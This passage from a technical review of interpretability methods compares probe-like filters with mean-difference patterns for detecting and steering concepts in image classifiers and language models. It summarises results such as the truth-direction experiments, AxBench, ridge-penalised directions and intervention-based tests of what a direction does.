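Pahde and colleagues ran the test on birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive product, so 0.5 means no consistent influence. Pattern-based scores for the class-defining parts were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. In two of the networks, filter-based scores understated how much the network depended on these parts.

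Pahde and colleagues also used concept vectors to correct networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp, by retraining them with a penalty on the gradient along the vector. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the attribution fell from 62 to 26 percent with the pattern, but only to between 54 and 60 percent with four kinds of filter. In ResNet18, the share hardly changed with any vector. The pattern raised ResNet18's accuracy on images with timestamps from 54 to 73 percent, compared with at most 60 percent for the filters, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 percent. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters when the task is to decide whether a concept is present.

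### Comparisons in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an early comparison of the two directions for steering. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", then used the directions on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A model labeled each statement as true or false while they added the direction to its activations or subtracted it. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

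| Model and training statements | Logistic probe: false to true / true to false | Mean difference: false to true / true to false |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, cities | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, cities and their negations | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the mean difference had a much larger effect. The results in the larger model were mixed.

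Part of the difference may come from step size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement made that direction's own probe give the same output as for the average true statement. For a filter, this step is the projection of the mean difference onto the filter, so it cannot be longer than the mean difference. In the Gaussian example, the filter's step has length 1.3 and the mean difference has length 3.

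In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by trying 14 strengths for each direction and keeping the best. They tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. Another language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. On average, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

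The mean difference and the probe were about equally good at detection, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, although in theory the probe, as a filter, should do better. One possible reason is that 144 texts are too few to learn which noise to cancel. Another is that the test included harder examples than the training set, such as texts using a related word in a different sense. A filter helps only if the noise is correlated as it was during training. Marks and Tegmark corrected their mean-difference probe for covariance only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

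The most controlled comparison is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They studied a range of directions between filter and pattern:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

This is the ridge formula again, with Σ for the covariance within each class and Δ for the mean difference. A small λ gives a filter that cancels as much noise as possible, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, each steering direction was scaled to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

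In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when λ was about one to three times the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference, where λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

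The size of the gap depended on the concept. With λ equal to the average variance, near the best value for detection, steering along the probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 percent more effective. That advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. For a third concept, questions the model could not answer, the probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

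These results support the idea that filters and patterns tend to suit different tasks. They also suggest that the best direction for steering may not be exactly the pattern.

### Concepts that occur together

Like any pattern, a mean difference also includes whatever varies together with the target. Suppose the activations contain two concepts, y and z:

x = a·y + c·z + noise

Suppose concept y adds a pattern a to a network's activations, and concept z adds a pattern c. If z is present in 90 percent of the examples with y and 10 percent of those without it, the difference between the two groups' mean activations is a + 0.8c. Adding this difference to the activations therefore also adds 80 percent of z's pattern. A filter for y can cancel z, provided that the two concepts sometimes occur apart. If the activations are noisy, though, the best probe may still use z as evidence for y.

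*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations for ordinary prompts with those for prompts modified to evoke six different concepts. The mean differences were nearly the same for all six because they mostly reflected the presence of a modification. The weights of trained probes, however, were almost perpendicular to one another, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15 in the largest Qwen model.

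The probes were better at telling the concepts apart, but perpendicular filters do not prove that the network represents the concepts along perpendicular directions, because each filter can cancel what the concepts share. A better comparison group can also remove this shared part from the mean difference. If two modifications add (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.96. Comparing the first with a neutral modification that adds (5, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0), which is specific to the first concept.

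Marks and Tegmark used negated statements for a similar purpose. True statements about cities also tend to be likely word sequences, but the relationship reverses for statements containing "not". Mixing both kinds makes likelihood a less reliable proxy for truth, and it made the mean difference more effective at getting both models to treat false statements as true.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained bird classifiers on images in which all waterbirds appeared over water and all landbirds over land. To find the direction for the background, they placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and took the mean difference in activations, so that the bird itself cancelled out. Penalising the network's reliance on this direction at its last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from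 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent. The mean difference worked better for this than the probes they tried. They note that it estimates the right direction only if the concept shifts activations in a fixed direction and other factors are controlled.

### Testing what a direction does

Even a perfectly measured pattern cannot show how adding it to the activations would affect a network's output. Two networks could have the same activations at one layer, and therefore the same averages and covariances, but different weights in later layers. Adding the same vector at that layer could then change one network's output but not the other's. Measuring the effect requires changing the activations and observing the output.

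Changing a model's output by shifting its activations along a direction does not show which concept the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from text without factual claims, labelled only by whether its last word was likely or unlikely. In LLaMA-2-13B, shifting activations along this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on judgements of truth, although probes trained on the same text classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance. The effect may have occurred because likelihood and truth were strongly correlated in the Spanish statements used for the test.

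Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a direction can predict a quantity well and have almost no effect on the model's answer. They trained linear regressions to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. For pairs of people, they replaced one person's activation along the regression's direction with the other's, then measured how far the model's answer was from the second person's decade of birth. When the regression had no penalty on its weights, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With the best ridge penalty, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the answer.

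The unpenalised regression put most of its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary, where a tiny chance covariance can produce a large weight. Replacing activations along such a direction also barely changes them. This probe predicted poorly on new people, but the problem is not limited to overfitting. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data better than the ridge probe, but replacing activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect.

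A very strong ridge penalty turns the weights towards the activations' covariance with birth year, which is the pattern. Yet in Llama-2-7B the replacements became less effective again when the penalty was too strong. Sampling error may explain this. One component of the activations has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. With 8,000 people, chance alone typically gives it a correlation of about 0.011 with birth year, and therefore a covariance of about 1.8 if birth year is scaled to a variance of 1. A component with a variance of 4 cannot have a covariance above 2 even if it predicts birth year perfectly. The estimated pattern can therefore point largely along a direction just because the activations vary a lot along it, as covariance maps of EEG can highlight eye movements. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the measured effect of interventions instead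 of by prediction accuracy.
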